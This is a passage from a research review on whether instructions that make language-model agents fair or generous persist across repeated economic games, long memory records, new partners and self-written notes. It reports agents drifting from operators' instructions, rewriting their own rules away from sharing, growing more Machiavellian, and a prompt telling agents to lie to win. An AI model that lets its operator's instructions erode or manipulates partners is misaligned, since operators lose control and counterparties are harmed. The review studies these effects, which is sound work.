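If prompted preferences revert as characters do, the result of a fading prompt depends on the model's default. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game offers two very different defaults: 18.7 of 20 tokens for Llama-3.3-70B and 5.4 for o1-mini. Suppose that one prompt makes either model contribute everything and another makes it contribute nothing, that each prompt then loses half its effect, and that the defaults stay where they are:

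| | Llama-3.3-70B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Told to contribute everything | 20 → 19.4 tokens | 20 → 12.7 tokens |
| Told to contribute nothing | 0 → 9.4 tokens | 0 → 2.7 tokens |

The same loss of prompt influence is nearly invisible in a Llama agent prompted to be generous and obvious in one prompted to be selfish. The pattern is reversed for o1-mini. A firm that tells its agent to bargain hard with suppliers could therefore see it gradually become kinder, while a firm using a different model could see its fair agent become stingy. A study that tests only one prompt on one model could conclude either that prompted preferences last or that they vanish, and its result might not hold for the other three combinations of model and prompt in the table.

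Selfish prompts may be more fragile than generous ones in most assistant models. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that models' tendency to please may draw them away from personas that depart from socially expected behaviour. The fictional characters' growing refusal of harmful requests fits that idea, as does Lu and colleagues' finding that, for Qwen and Llama, "generous" was among the five traits whose internal signature was closest to the default assistant's. But a model can sound generous and still keep its tokens, and o1-mini's default behaviour is far from generous when the game rewards free-riding.

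An experiment could separate reversion from other kinds of drift by running two agents on the same model, one prompted to be generous and one prompted to be selfish, each with a matched copy that lacks the instruction. Reversion would bring each agent's behaviour closer to its copy's. If the default itself changed, for instance because the partner became hostile, all the agents, including the copies, would shift in the same direction, and the gaps between them could remain.

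An operator who wants fairness is safer with a model that is fair by default, because its behaviour would change little if the prompt lost its influence. But defaults can change between releases, as they did between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 in the centipede game. A firm that moved its buyer agent to a newer model could discover that the agent's fairness had come mostly from the old model's default and very little from the firm's instruction.

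## How the record of past rounds overrides a disposition

An agent's history with a partner can lead it to stop being fair, even if its instruction to be fair is as strong as ever. Suppose the crate supplier delivers late in the third week. The buyer offers $70 for the next order instead of $80, and the supplier responds by serving other customers first, so that order is late too. All of this stays in the buyer's context. It is evidence that the supplier is unreliable. It is also an example of how this buyer treats this supplier, and language models tend to continue the patterns in a text. Both effects make another low offer more likely, and that offer is then added to the context as well.

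A longer record makes the spiral more likely to start and harder to stop. Suppose that each of two players defects by accident in 1% of rounds, and that a player turns hostile whenever it can see a defection in the record. A two-round record contains four moves, so it has a 4% chance of including an accidental defection. An 80-round record contains 160 moves, which raises the chance to 80%. Recovery also takes longer. After many rounds of mutual defection, one round of mutual cooperation is enough to make half of a two-round record cooperative, but an 80-round record requires 40 such rounds.

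### Seven models, four games and up to 80 visible rounds

The largest test of this effect is *The Memory Curse*, which had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds. It tested seven open models and varied the visible history from 0 to 80 rounds, with three runs of every combination. In each round, the prompt gave the rules, the visible moves and payoffs, and a 99% chance that another round would follow. It told the player to maximise its own long-run total payoff and to write out its reasoning before choosing.

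The four games were a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a traveler's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players each kept or contributed one point. The trust game was simplified so that both players moved at once, earning 10 points each if both cooperated and 4 each if both defected. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points. Both received the lower claim, but the player who claimed less gained 2 points and the player who claimed more lost 2. If both claimed 5, each would get 5, but a player who undercut to 4 would get 6, so the researchers counted only a claim of 5 as cooperation.

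These are some of the cooperation rates:

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 3.8% | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

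When they could see no past rounds, most models defected most of the time. Cooperation usually peaked when the players could see between one and five rounds. The researchers classified 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as "cursed", meaning cooperation fell as the history grew longer, and the other ten as "immune", meaning cooperation stayed at 95% or above.

The two groups are less distinct than these labels suggest. Some of the drops were small, such as Mistral-7B's in the trust game. The immune combinations were immune only once the players had some history, and one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, fell to 90.2% at a history length of 10. Immunity also depended on the game as well as the model. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma at every history length above zero, but it almost never cooperated in the trust game once it could see 80 rounds.

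A long record also made the outcome less predictable. When Llama-4-Scout played the public goods game with two visible rounds, the standard deviation of the cooperation rate across its three runs was 0.2 points. With 80 visible rounds, it was 24 points. This suggests that a few early moves, which differ by chance between runs, can determine how the rest of the game goes. An operator who tests a buying agent only once on a long record could therefore overestimate or underestimate how cooperative it usually is.

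### What in the record lowers cooperation

The drop in cooperation could come from the length of the record or from what it contains. To test this, the researchers kept the trust-game record at 80 rounds but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. With only the last two rounds real, cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 2.2% to 87.9% for Llama-4-Scout and from 9.5% to 84.0% for Gemma-3-12B. It rose less for GPT-OSS-20B (3.4% to 36.3%) and Mistral-7B (34.8% to 45.4%). When the last 40 rounds were real, most of the gain disappeared.

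All five models also cooperated more when given 78 invented rounds and two real ones than when given two real rounds alone. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, cooperated 97.4% of the time with the longer history and 50.8% with the shorter one. A long cooperative record can therefore support cooperation better than a short one, so a long memory is not harmful in itself. Dilution of the system prompt is also an unlikely explanation for the fall, because cooperation recovered without the record getting any shorter, and an 80-round record in this format probably takes up only a few thousand tokens.

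However, this test can't distinguish continuing a pattern from responding to evidence. Eighty rounds of invented cooperation set a pattern, but they are also (false) evidence that the partner is trustworthy, which would lead a careful player to cooperate more. A variant in the traveler's dilemma has the same limitation. The researchers filled the old rounds with a mixture of mutual high and mutual low claims, roughly in the proportions of the real record. GPT-OSS-20B then made the cooperative claim 3.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% when all the invented rounds were cooperative. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout cooperated almost always in both cases.

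A second experiment paired a player that could see two past rounds with a copy of the same model that could see 80. Both played the same game, so the difference in visible history is the most obvious reason for any difference in behaviour. In the trust game, the player with the short memory cooperated more in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. However, that player was always player 1, and the paper describes the payoffs as depending on a player's role, so the role may have contributed to the gap.

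The results for groups of three were less consistent. With GPT-OSS-20B, a lone short-memory player contributed 37.7% of the time while its two long-memory partners contributed 5.0%. The researchers describe distrust as spreading from long-memory players to the rest, but with Llama-4-Scout, mixed groups cooperated about 90% of the time, more than groups in which everyone had a short memory (82.6%) or a long one (45.8%).

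Written reasoning made the fall in cooperation worse in some cases. With 80 visible rounds of the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% when it gave only its move. The researchers found that this reasoning often listed past defections, which may make retaliation easier to justify. Their full results are more mixed than the examples they highlight, which come from the game with the largest gap for each model. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game fell from 90.6% to 1.6% without written reasoning. With 80 visible rounds of the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time when it reasoned and never when it answered directly.

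The researchers also counted words in 378,000 pieces of reasoning. At a history length of 80, forward-looking terms such as "future" and "reputation" made up 50% of the tracked terms in immune combinations and 34% in cursed ones. As the record grew, cooperative words became rarer, by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B, while defensive words such as "risk" and "betray" did not become more frequent. This is only a correlation, because a player that has stopped cooperating has less reason to write about cooperation.

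To test whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, the researchers trained Mistral-7B further on 1,751 examples of such reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 past rounds visible, the model's contributions in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. Cooperation also rose in games it had not trained on, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma. The researchers selected examples for their reasoning, not for the move that followed, but 98% ended in cooperation. The training may therefore have taught the model to cooperate regardless of its reasoning. Training a second copy on examples that end in cooperation without looking ahead, and testing both copies against a partner who exploits them, would help check this.

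### A fall in cooperation without a change in preference

None of these players had a prompted social preference, so *The Memory Curse* measures how the record of past rounds overrides a model's default behaviour, not an instruction to be fair. That default includes a goal, because the players were prompted to maximise their own payoff.

Much of the fall in cooperation may be strategic adaptation. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player whose opponent always defects earns 100 points a round by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Once two players have started defecting, each has a good reason to continue, although their preferences haven't changed since round one.

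A fair player could behave in the same way. The player described earlier, with both of Fehr and Schmidt's weights at 0.5, cooperates only if it puts the chance of its partner cooperating above 0.875. Suppose its preference stays fixed and it estimates that chance from the share of cooperative moves in the rounds it can see. Its partner defects for 11 rounds and then always cooperates. If the player can see the last two rounds, it resumes cooperating after its partner has cooperated twice. If it can see the last 80, it goes on defecting for about 70 rounds, because the 11 defections keep its estimate at or below 69 out of 80, or 0.86, until they start to drop out of view.

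The long-memory player's behaviour is still not sensible, because it treats a defection from 70 rounds ago as being as informative as the partner's last move, which is a poor way to predict what the partner will do next. Mistrust also greatly lowered the players' payoffs in the experiment. Steady cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would have earned 200 points a round, but GPT-OSS-20B's average fell from 189 with two past rounds visible to 114 with 80.

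Some of the written reasoning looks more like copying than adaptation. In round 500 of one public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B only repeated the record's line for the previous round before defecting again. By contrast, when Gemma-3-12B could see two rounds of the trust game, it decided to cooperate after a defection to break the pattern. When it could see 80 rounds, it noted that its partner always defected and chose to keep matching its partner. These are single examples that the researchers chose to illustrate their argument, so they don't show how much of the fall comes from copying and how much from adaptation.

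### Generous and extortionate partners

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested how five small open models adapt to a partner with a fixed strategy. The models played 30-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against four programs, some generous and some extortionate, with 50 games against each. The strongly generous program always cooperated after the model cooperated, and sometimes after it defected. The strongly extortionate program defected first, never cooperated after the model defected, and cooperated only 69% of the time after both had cooperated.

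The researchers subtracted each model's cooperation rate with extortionate partners from its rate with generous ones. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, had a gap of 0.53, and a DeepSeek reasoning model had a gap of 0.33. The gap was only 0.02 for a third reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, and 0.07 for Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary chat model. Llama-3.1-8B, another chat model, cooperated more with extortionate partners than with generous ones (−0.12). It was also more likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

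Qwen also sometimes concluded that it should defect whatever the partner was like. It reasoned that if the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* points this round and defecting earns 4*p* + 1. This is an error because it ignores the effect of Qwen's move on the partner's next one. Against the strongly generous program, a player who always defects earns about 2.2 points a round in the long run, while one who always cooperates earns 3.

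Jung and colleagues then added a line to the prompt saying that the best move for a single round may not produce the highest total score. Qwen's gap rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous partners. Llama's gap hardly changed (−0.12 to −0.10). The line mentioned only the player's own score, so it made Qwen more cooperative without giving it a social preference. This fits the evidence from fine-tuning that looking ahead supports cooperation, but the researchers tested the line on only these two models.

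Qwen's treatment of extortionate partners is harder to explain as a pursuit of points. Always cooperating with the strongly extortionate program earns a player about 1.9 points a round and the program about 3.7, while always defecting earns the player 1. A purely selfish player who knew the program's rule would therefore keep cooperating despite the unequal split, but Qwen's cooperation collapsed quickly with or without the added line. Qwen may not have inferred the rule, or it may have behaved like people who dislike being behind. Either way, a similar agent buying crates might give up a profitable relationship with a supplier who takes most of the gains.

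The study also includes a prompted cooperative persona, so it is one of the few with direct evidence on how a record affects an instruction. The researchers formed groups of five copies of a model and told some or all of the copies to be "resilient cooperators". The prompt told these agents to cooperate by default, treat occasional defections as mistakes, punish briefly if at all and then try to restore cooperation. Each pair played ten rounds at a time, and agents also saw anonymous records from earlier games.

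When three of the five agents had no persona, the agents with the persona cooperated less than they did in groups where everyone had it, by 3.5 percentage points for Qwen, 19 for DeepSeek and 23.5 for Gemma. The prompt allowed brief retaliation, so an agent could retaliate against more defections and still be following it. But "brief" is open to interpretation. If two agents each answer every defection with one of their own, they can go on punishing each other for the rest of the game. The results don't show whether that happened.

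### The same decline in groups of people

According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, experiments since the 1980s have found that people's contributions also tend to fall in repeated public goods games. This could happen without any change in preference if each member of a group gave slightly less than the others had given, as the programs in Bin Tareaf's game did.

The decline depends on what players can do about free-riders. In an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, people could choose in each round between a group whose members could punish or reward one another and a group without sanctions. By the end, 92.9% chose the group with sanctions. Across all rounds, contributions averaged 18.3 of 20 tokens. People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues modelled an experiment with language models on this one. Every model rewarded more often than it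 punished, including Llama-3.3-70B, whose average contribution was slightly higher than people's.

Human contributions fall from one round to the next, whereas *The Memory Curse* compares whole games that differ in how many past rounds the models could see. A model's cooperation could stay flat over time at every history length and still be lower with 80 visible rounds than with 2. Groups of models also often lack the human decline. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, for example, only o1-mini's contributions fell steadily.

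Memory may affect people in a similar way. *The Memory Curse* cites a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which cooperation fell when people's memory of past rounds was too long. But people normally forget old grievances or remember them only vaguely, while an agent with the full record rereads the account of every late delivery word for word at each order. This is a reason to expect an old quarrel to affect an agent for longer, although no one has directly compared people and agents over hundreds of rounds.

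### Adding a fairness prompt at each history length

To learn whether a record overrides a prompted preference, researchers could repeat the 500-round experiment with and without an instruction to be fair, at every history length. Gemma-3-12B in the trust game would suit this test because its cooperation falls from about 51% with two visible rounds to 32% with ten and 10% with 80. Suppose the instruction raises cooperation by 30 points at a history length of two. The table gives the measured default and three invented outcomes for the instructed agent:

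| | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured default, no instruction | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Instruction keeps its full effect | 81% | 62% | 40% |
| Record overrides the instruction | 81% | 47% | 13% |
| Instruction prevents the spiral | 81% | 80% | 79% |

In the second row, the instructed agent's cooperation falls by half, but the instruction still adds 30 points at every length, so the fall comes entirely from a decline in default cooperation. In the third row, only a tenth of the instruction's effect remains at 80 rounds. In the last row, the effect grows from 30 to 69 points because a fair agent rarely defects first and the record stays cooperative.

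That last outcome could be fragile, even though it would look like a strong and lasting preference. The instruction might affect only how often the agent defects first, not how it responds to a defection. To check, the researchers could run the matched comparison, with and without the instruction, on a record full of defections. If the two copies respond alike, a supplier who defects first could undo the instruction's benefit. The invented cooperative rounds could serve as a second fixed record. If the instructed copy cooperates much more than the other on the record of defections but not on the cooperative one, then the instruction makes the agent more forgiving.

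The closest evidence comes from *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), which combined assigned personalities with different memory lengths. Agents run by Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around a two-dimensional space and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. As memory grew longer, stable clusters of cooperators gave way to clusters that repeatedly formed and collapsed, and then to scattered defection. This happened whether or not the agents had personality scores in their prompts, which suggests that describing an agent's character doesn't prevent the effect. But personality scores are a weaker test than an instruction to be fair, because they don't specify how the agent should weigh other agents' payoffs.

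That study also found that even a minimal memory sharply reduced cooperation, whereas most of the models in *The Memory Curse* cooperated far more with one or two visible rounds than with none. The two studies used different models, games and prompts, so the best history length for one agent may be a bad choice for another.

An experiment of this kind should also report results by round. With a history length of 80, the record grows until round 80, after which old rounds drop out and its length stays constant. If the gap between the instructed agent and its copy keeps shrinking between rounds 80 and 500, the cause would have to be a change in what the record contains, since its length is no longer growing.

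The choice of game matters as much as the number of rounds, because the persistence ratio needs a sizeable gap at the start. In the prisoner's dilemma with two visible rounds, six of the seven models already cooperated at least 96.9% of the time, so an instruction to be fair could raise their cooperation very little. In the trust game, most models had nearly stopped cooperating by 80 rounds without being told to, so an instruction to be selfish could lower their cooperation very little. The prisoner's dilemma would test that instruction better, because five of the models cooperated in every round at 80 visible rounds and any lasting selfishness would be easy to see.

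## New partners, and what the agent carries to them

Suppose the unreliable supplier goes out of business and the crate buyer has to order from a company it has never dealt with. The new supplier has done nothing wrong, so a buyer whose fairness instruction still works should treat it much as it treated the old one on day one. Whether it does depends partly on what the surrounding program puts in the context when the partner changes:

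| Arrangement | What the agent reads before its first order | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | The system prompt | The buyer starts again as on day one |
| One transcript | The system prompt and the record with all earlier suppliers | Old grievances can lower the offer to the new supplier |
| Self-written notes | The system prompt and a summary that the agent wrote | The offer depends on what the agent kept, dropped or reworded |

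Starting a fresh context with each new supplier confines any loss of the instruction's influence to that relationship. If, for illustration, the instruction's effect halved every 50 orders, a buyer that changed suppliers every 20 orders would never lose more than about a quarter of it. But the buyer would also remember nothing about past suppliers, so one that cheated it in March could return in June and get the opening terms again.

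When one transcript covers all partners, a new partner can get a worse offer for two reasons. The model may continue the pattern of low offers in the record, or it may draw a reasonable conclusion about suppliers in general. As an example of the second, the player described earlier cooperates only if it thinks its partner's chance of cooperating is above 0.875. If 17 of its first 20 partners cooperated, it might estimate a 0.85 chance for the next one and defect. This is strategic adaptation, but to earlier partners' behavior rather than the new partner's.

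An agent's behavior toward new partners is hardest to predict when it carries over notes it wrote itself. The operator's line about fairness may still be in the system prompt while the agent has written in its notes that it should open at $65 because suppliers can't be trusted. In some systems, the text that the agent rewrites includes the instruction itself.

### Strangers with a track record

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared how models treat a long-term partner and a series of strangers. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own points and stated an 80% chance that another round would follow. In one condition, agents kept the same partners and saw the last three rounds. In two others, they met randomly chosen partners every round and saw those partners'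 recent rounds. One of these two also showed the recent rounds of the partners' earlier partners.

The table gives average earnings, rescaled so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates:

| Game | Played once | Same partner | New partners, their record visible | New partners, longer chain of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
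| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

The models did worse with the longer chain of records, although in theory it should help. A partner who defected last round may have been punishing someone who deserved it, and only the longer chain shows whether that was so. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a strategy that uses this information to defect only against players who defected without good reason can sustain full cooperation among strangers, if the game is likely enough to continue. The models may have used the extra information badly, or the records may have been poorly worded.

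The models also cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with a partner who had no history. This comparison mixes the effect of the partner's record with the effect of the agent's own experience. Partners without a history exist only in the first round, before any agent has met a defector. By the time a partner has a good record, the agent has had bad experiences of its own. Giving an agent in its first round a partner with an invented cooperative record would show which effect explains the result. The models' response to defectors was much clearer. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round.

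Cooperation may also have declined over the rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. When agents met new partners and saw only those partners' own records, the score was 0.54 with a 70% chance of another round, 0.41 with 80% and 0.32 with 90%. A longer expected future should encourage cooperation, so the score should have risen. But the score gives later rounds more weight when the game is more likely to continue, so falling cooperation would produce this pattern. Noise could also explain part of it, since there were only three repetitions of each match-up.

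None of these agents had a prompted social preference, so the results describe default behavior under a selfish goal. They still matter for agents told to be fair, because they show how much default behavior can change with a new partner.

Reputation worked better when agents could choose their partners. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had each agent write a short assessment of every agent it met, with a score from −1 to 1. The agent updated the assessment after each meeting or piece of gossip, then decided whether to keep the connection. It also assessed itself, based on its assigned description and its latest encounter. In a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing task and an investment game, this system prevented the breakdown in cooperation that occurred without it. Removing any one component lowered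 cooperation.

Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut off those who exploited them. That is good for the group, but it is weak evidence that a disposition survives a change of partner, because an agent surrounded by cooperators has little reason to stop cooperating. Similarly, a crate buyer might keep offering $80 because it can drop late suppliers, and its fairness could turn out to be much weaker with the first supplier it can't drop.

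### A grievance against this partner or against someone else

The most direct evidence on strangers comes from Wu and Xiao, who found, as described earlier, that a report that someone had kept a credit detectably reduced giving only when that person was the current partner. This suggests that one bad report doesn't make a model less generous to others in general. The reaction to the current partner kept its direction through five rewordings and appeared in five of the six models tested.

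The evidence does not rule out a small spillover. With only 24 to 48 decisions per condition, a 10-percentage-point drop in giving after a third-party report could easily have gone undetected. The report was also only one sentence, much less than a transcript with several bad suppliers in it, and the prompt contained no fairness instruction.

How a record describes a partner also affects how models respond. When a report gave the number of participants who had complained about a partner, but not the percentage, the stated population size made no detectable difference. When the report added the percentage, the models took population size into account as well. A buyer told that five customers complained might therefore treat a large supplier and a small one alike, but distinguish between them if the record also included the percentage, such as 2% or 50%.

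Extending the experiment to a full transcript would separate a preference about people in general from a reaction to one partner. The experimenter takes the buyer's record of 199 orders with a supplier who became unreliable and gives it to four copies of the model. Two copies place order 200 with the same supplier and two place it with a new one. Within each pair, one copy has the line about fairness and the other doesn't. Suppose that on day one the buyer offers $80 with the instruction and $72 without it. These invented results show what the test could find, with the offer under the instruction given first:

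| | Old supplier | New supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer reacts only to the old supplier | $70 / $62 | $80 / $72 |
| Grievance spreads to strangers | $70 / $62 | $70 / $62 |
| Instruction fades | $63 / $62 | $73 / $72 |

In the first row, the buyer pays the old supplier less for bad service and treats the new one as it would have on day one. In the second, the instruction still adds $8 to every offer, so the persistence ratio is 1, but the buyer offers the new supplier less because of the old one's conduct. In the third, the instruction adds only $1, so the persistence ratio is about 0.13, but the new supplier's offer is higher than in the second row. An experimenter who looked only at offers to the new supplier would therefore judge the fading instruction to be a smaller problem than the carryover from the old supplier.

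The result in the second row could mean that the buyer has become less fair or only more suspicious. A dictator game with the new supplier would help, because the buyer's choice there doesn't depend on whether it trusts the supplier. If the buyer shares as much as it did on day one, it probably expects bad service from strangers but values their payoff as before. If the copies with and without the instruction both share less, the default has changed.

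Testing the agent in a fresh context cannot show any of this, because the new supplier's offer would be the same whatever had happened before. Letting the agent write its own notes makes the test harder to interpret, since the wording of the notes can also change. The test also needs a control transcript of the same length in which the old supplier was reliable, to separate the effect of a bad partner from the effect of a long record.

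### When the instruction is in the agent's own notes

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) simulated an economy of 100 farms, half growing barley and half hops, for 100 rounds. A language model, gpt-6-luna, made the farms' decisions. Each farm's only memory from one round to the next was a "constitution" of at most ten short principles, which also served as its instructions. In every round, the program matched each barley farm with a random hops farm. Each farm read a summary of the other's constitution and accepted or refused to trade. If both accepted, they made beer, and each decided how much of its share to give to humans and how much to invest in acquiring more farms. Each farm then revised its constitution.

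The prompted preference here concerns humans, not trading partners. All the farms in a simulation started with the same constitution, and Chassang compared four versions:

- The altruist's constitution told it to return at least 50% of its beer to humans, and to avoid planting rotten seeds.
- The altruistic enforcer also refused partners who did not commit to returning at least 40%.
- The norm enforcer also refused partners who weren't selective about their own partners.
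- The pragmatic norm enforcer had similar rules but returned only 30% when its partner made no commitment to share, and relaxed its trading rules when sharing across the economy fell below 40%.

These are averages over ten runs of each:

| Starting constitution | Share of beer returned to humans | Units of beer returned | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
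| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

All four fell well short of 50%. In the last twenty rounds, the first three returned about 6%. The sharing rules became weaker or conditional, or gave way to advice about growth and seed yields, and rarely vanished at once. The norm enforcers preserved sharing longer than the simpler enforcers, but they refused so many trades that humans received about the same amount of beer. The four constitutions ranked in the same order in ten further runs of each on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

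Refusals lasted longer than generosity. At the end of the simulation, farms were giving very little to humans but still rejecting many trades. A crate buyer that keeps its own notes might likewise retain "refuse unreliable suppliers" long after dropping "pay reliable ones a fair price", because only the second rule costs money, even though both began as part of the same disposition.

Much of this decline did not come from agents changing their minds. The agents revised their own constitutions, with instructions to keep existing principles and add new observations. Each round, there was also a 25% chance that the program would have one of a farm's ten slots rewritten from scratch, using only the latest round's events. If every slot was equally likely to be chosen, a given sharing rule had a 2.5% chance of disappearing this way each round. Half of all sharing rules would then be gone after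 about 27 rounds, even if the agents' own revisions kept them all intact.

The third process was competition. The program replaced 40 of the 100 farms every round, and new farms inherited the constitution of the farm that won them. Farms that invested more beer won more new farms. Suppose every trade succeeds, 1% of farms keep and invest all their beer, and the rest invest half. A selfish farm then wins new farms at twice the rate of a sharing one. If growth followed these averages, selfish farms would be in the majority after about 15 rounds, even though no farm had changed its constitution.

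Refusing to trade with selfish farms protects sharing only while those farms are rare. If selfish farms make up a share *u* of the population and enforcers refuse to deal with them, a selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability *u* and invests everything, while an enforcer finds one with probability 1 − *u* and invests half. Selfish farms therefore grow faster once *u* exceeds one third. The pragmatic constitution is meant to avoid this outcome by calling for fewer sacrifices when sharing is already declining.

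A firm with a single buying agent has no forced rewrites and no rival farms, so only the agent's own revisions are directly relevant to it. Chassang did not report the effect of those revisions separately, but rerunning the simulation without forced rewrites or replacement would isolate it. The study also had no farms that started without a sharing rule, so it is unclear whether the 6% at the end is close to the model's default in this game, which would make the decline a reversion, or is just the point that competition had reached by round 100.

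Where the operator's instruction is stored probably matters a great deal. Few of Atif and colleagues' agents drifted, perhaps because their assigned personas were stored outside the summaries they wrote. A farm, by contrast, could edit its sharing rule every round.

### Revisions that do not concern other people

An agent may add a lot to its own description without changing how it says it will treat others. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put 25 agents in a simulated desert where they had to find water to survive and could trade, talk or attack. Each agent had a fixed original profile listing its values, personality, goals and moral "boundaries" (things it would not do), and a copy it could edit. The assigned characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. After accumulating enough important memories, an agent read both profiles and decided whether to revise the copy.

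In one set of runs, the seven ruthless agents gained nine boundaries between them when water was cheapest. After Ng and colleagues merged close paraphrases and sorted the rest, the net gain in boundaries protecting other agents was just one. A ruthless agent called Mire started with no boundaries and added five, but four of them concerned only itself or had no moral content. Across the whole pilot, 27 of the 111 added boundaries were about self-deception, such as a promise not to "rationalize inaction as strategy". Because models trained to be helpful might be expected to pull ruthless characters towards kindness, an operator who saw a ruthless agent writing more moral rules could easily mistake this for reversion to a kinder default.

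This evidence is very thin. The pilot had nine runs on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with the same 25 characters each time. Most agents died, often before they could revise anything. In a separate study of how easily agents were prompted to reflect, only 8 of 75 agent histories included a revision. Ng and colleagues ran no agents without a persona, so they cannot tell whether the new boundaries came from the model's training, the harsh setting or a prompt that put the old and new profiles side by side. One person's judgements also shaped how they sorted the boundaries.

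They also measured what agents wrote about themselves, not whether their conduct changed. A more useful test for the crate buyer would be to save its notes at regular intervals, then give an early version to one copy of the model and a late version to another, with the same system prompt and the same first order from a new supplier. If the copy with the late notes offers less, the buyer has carried something from its old suppliers to the new one. Repeating the test without the line about fairness would show whether the notes have also weakened that instruction.

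## Reminders and other ways to hold a preference in place

An operator whose crate-buying agent is becoming less fair can change the text the model reads, the weights it learned in training, or its activations, which are the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Changing the text usually means repeating the instruction. This costs little and is often the only option for a firm that rents its model from a developer, but the evidence on whether it works is contradictory.

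### Repeating the prompt in a competitive game

The evidence against reminders comes from *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than 3,500 games among three copies of a model. Each game was a five-round prisoner's dilemma, game of chicken (where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both) or stag hunt (where mutual cooperation scores highest but cooperating alone scores nothing). In every round, each player sent a short message and then chose whether to cooperate with or defect against each opponent. Some versions of the prisoner's dilemma included a promised bonus for the winner and a threat to shut down the player with the lowest score.

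The default system prompt described the model as a competitive game player and told it to read the instructions carefully and follow the required format. A benevolent version added that the player valued cooperation and the well-being of others. A malicious version told it to win by any means, including lying. Some games had three default players, and others had one player of each type.

Before and after each game, the researchers gave the default player questionnaires on twelve traits, with up to 1,000 yes/no questions per trait. The score for a trait is the share of answers that match it. In some of the mixed games, they repeated the system prompt just before each of the player's turns, and in others they also added statements of the model's own initial traits. They drew these statements from the questionnaires for every trait on which the model had scored above 0.85 before the game. One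 example is that it is important to treat other people with kindness and respect.

The table shows how scores changed from before to after the game for agreeableness and for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others:

| | Three default players | Mixed players | Mixed, prompt repeated | Mixed, prompt and trait statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreeableness** | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.17 | −0.32 | −0.46 | −0.06 |
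| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.04 | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Machiavellianism** | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.06 | +0.36 | +0.45 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.09 | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Llama and DeepSeek became less agreeable even among other default players, and the drop was larger in the mixed games. Qwen and gpt-oss scored about the same in both settings, so only two of the four models clearly show the "contagion" in the paper's title. Repeating the prompt made the scores worse for three models. Adding trait statements prevented most of the change, though Llama still ended 0.20 higher on the view that the ends justify the means.

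The trait statements also worked better when they came more often. Chang and colleagues tested reminders on 25% and 75% of turns only in the prisoner's dilemma, and on 50% and 100% of turns across all the games, so the fair comparisons are within each pair. With trait statements, Llama's loss of agreeableness shrank from 0.35 at 25% to 0.22 at 75%, and from 0.16 at 50% to 0.06 at 100%. With the repeated prompt alone, the loss grew slightly in both pairs, from 0.50 to 0.56 and from 0.41 to 0.46.

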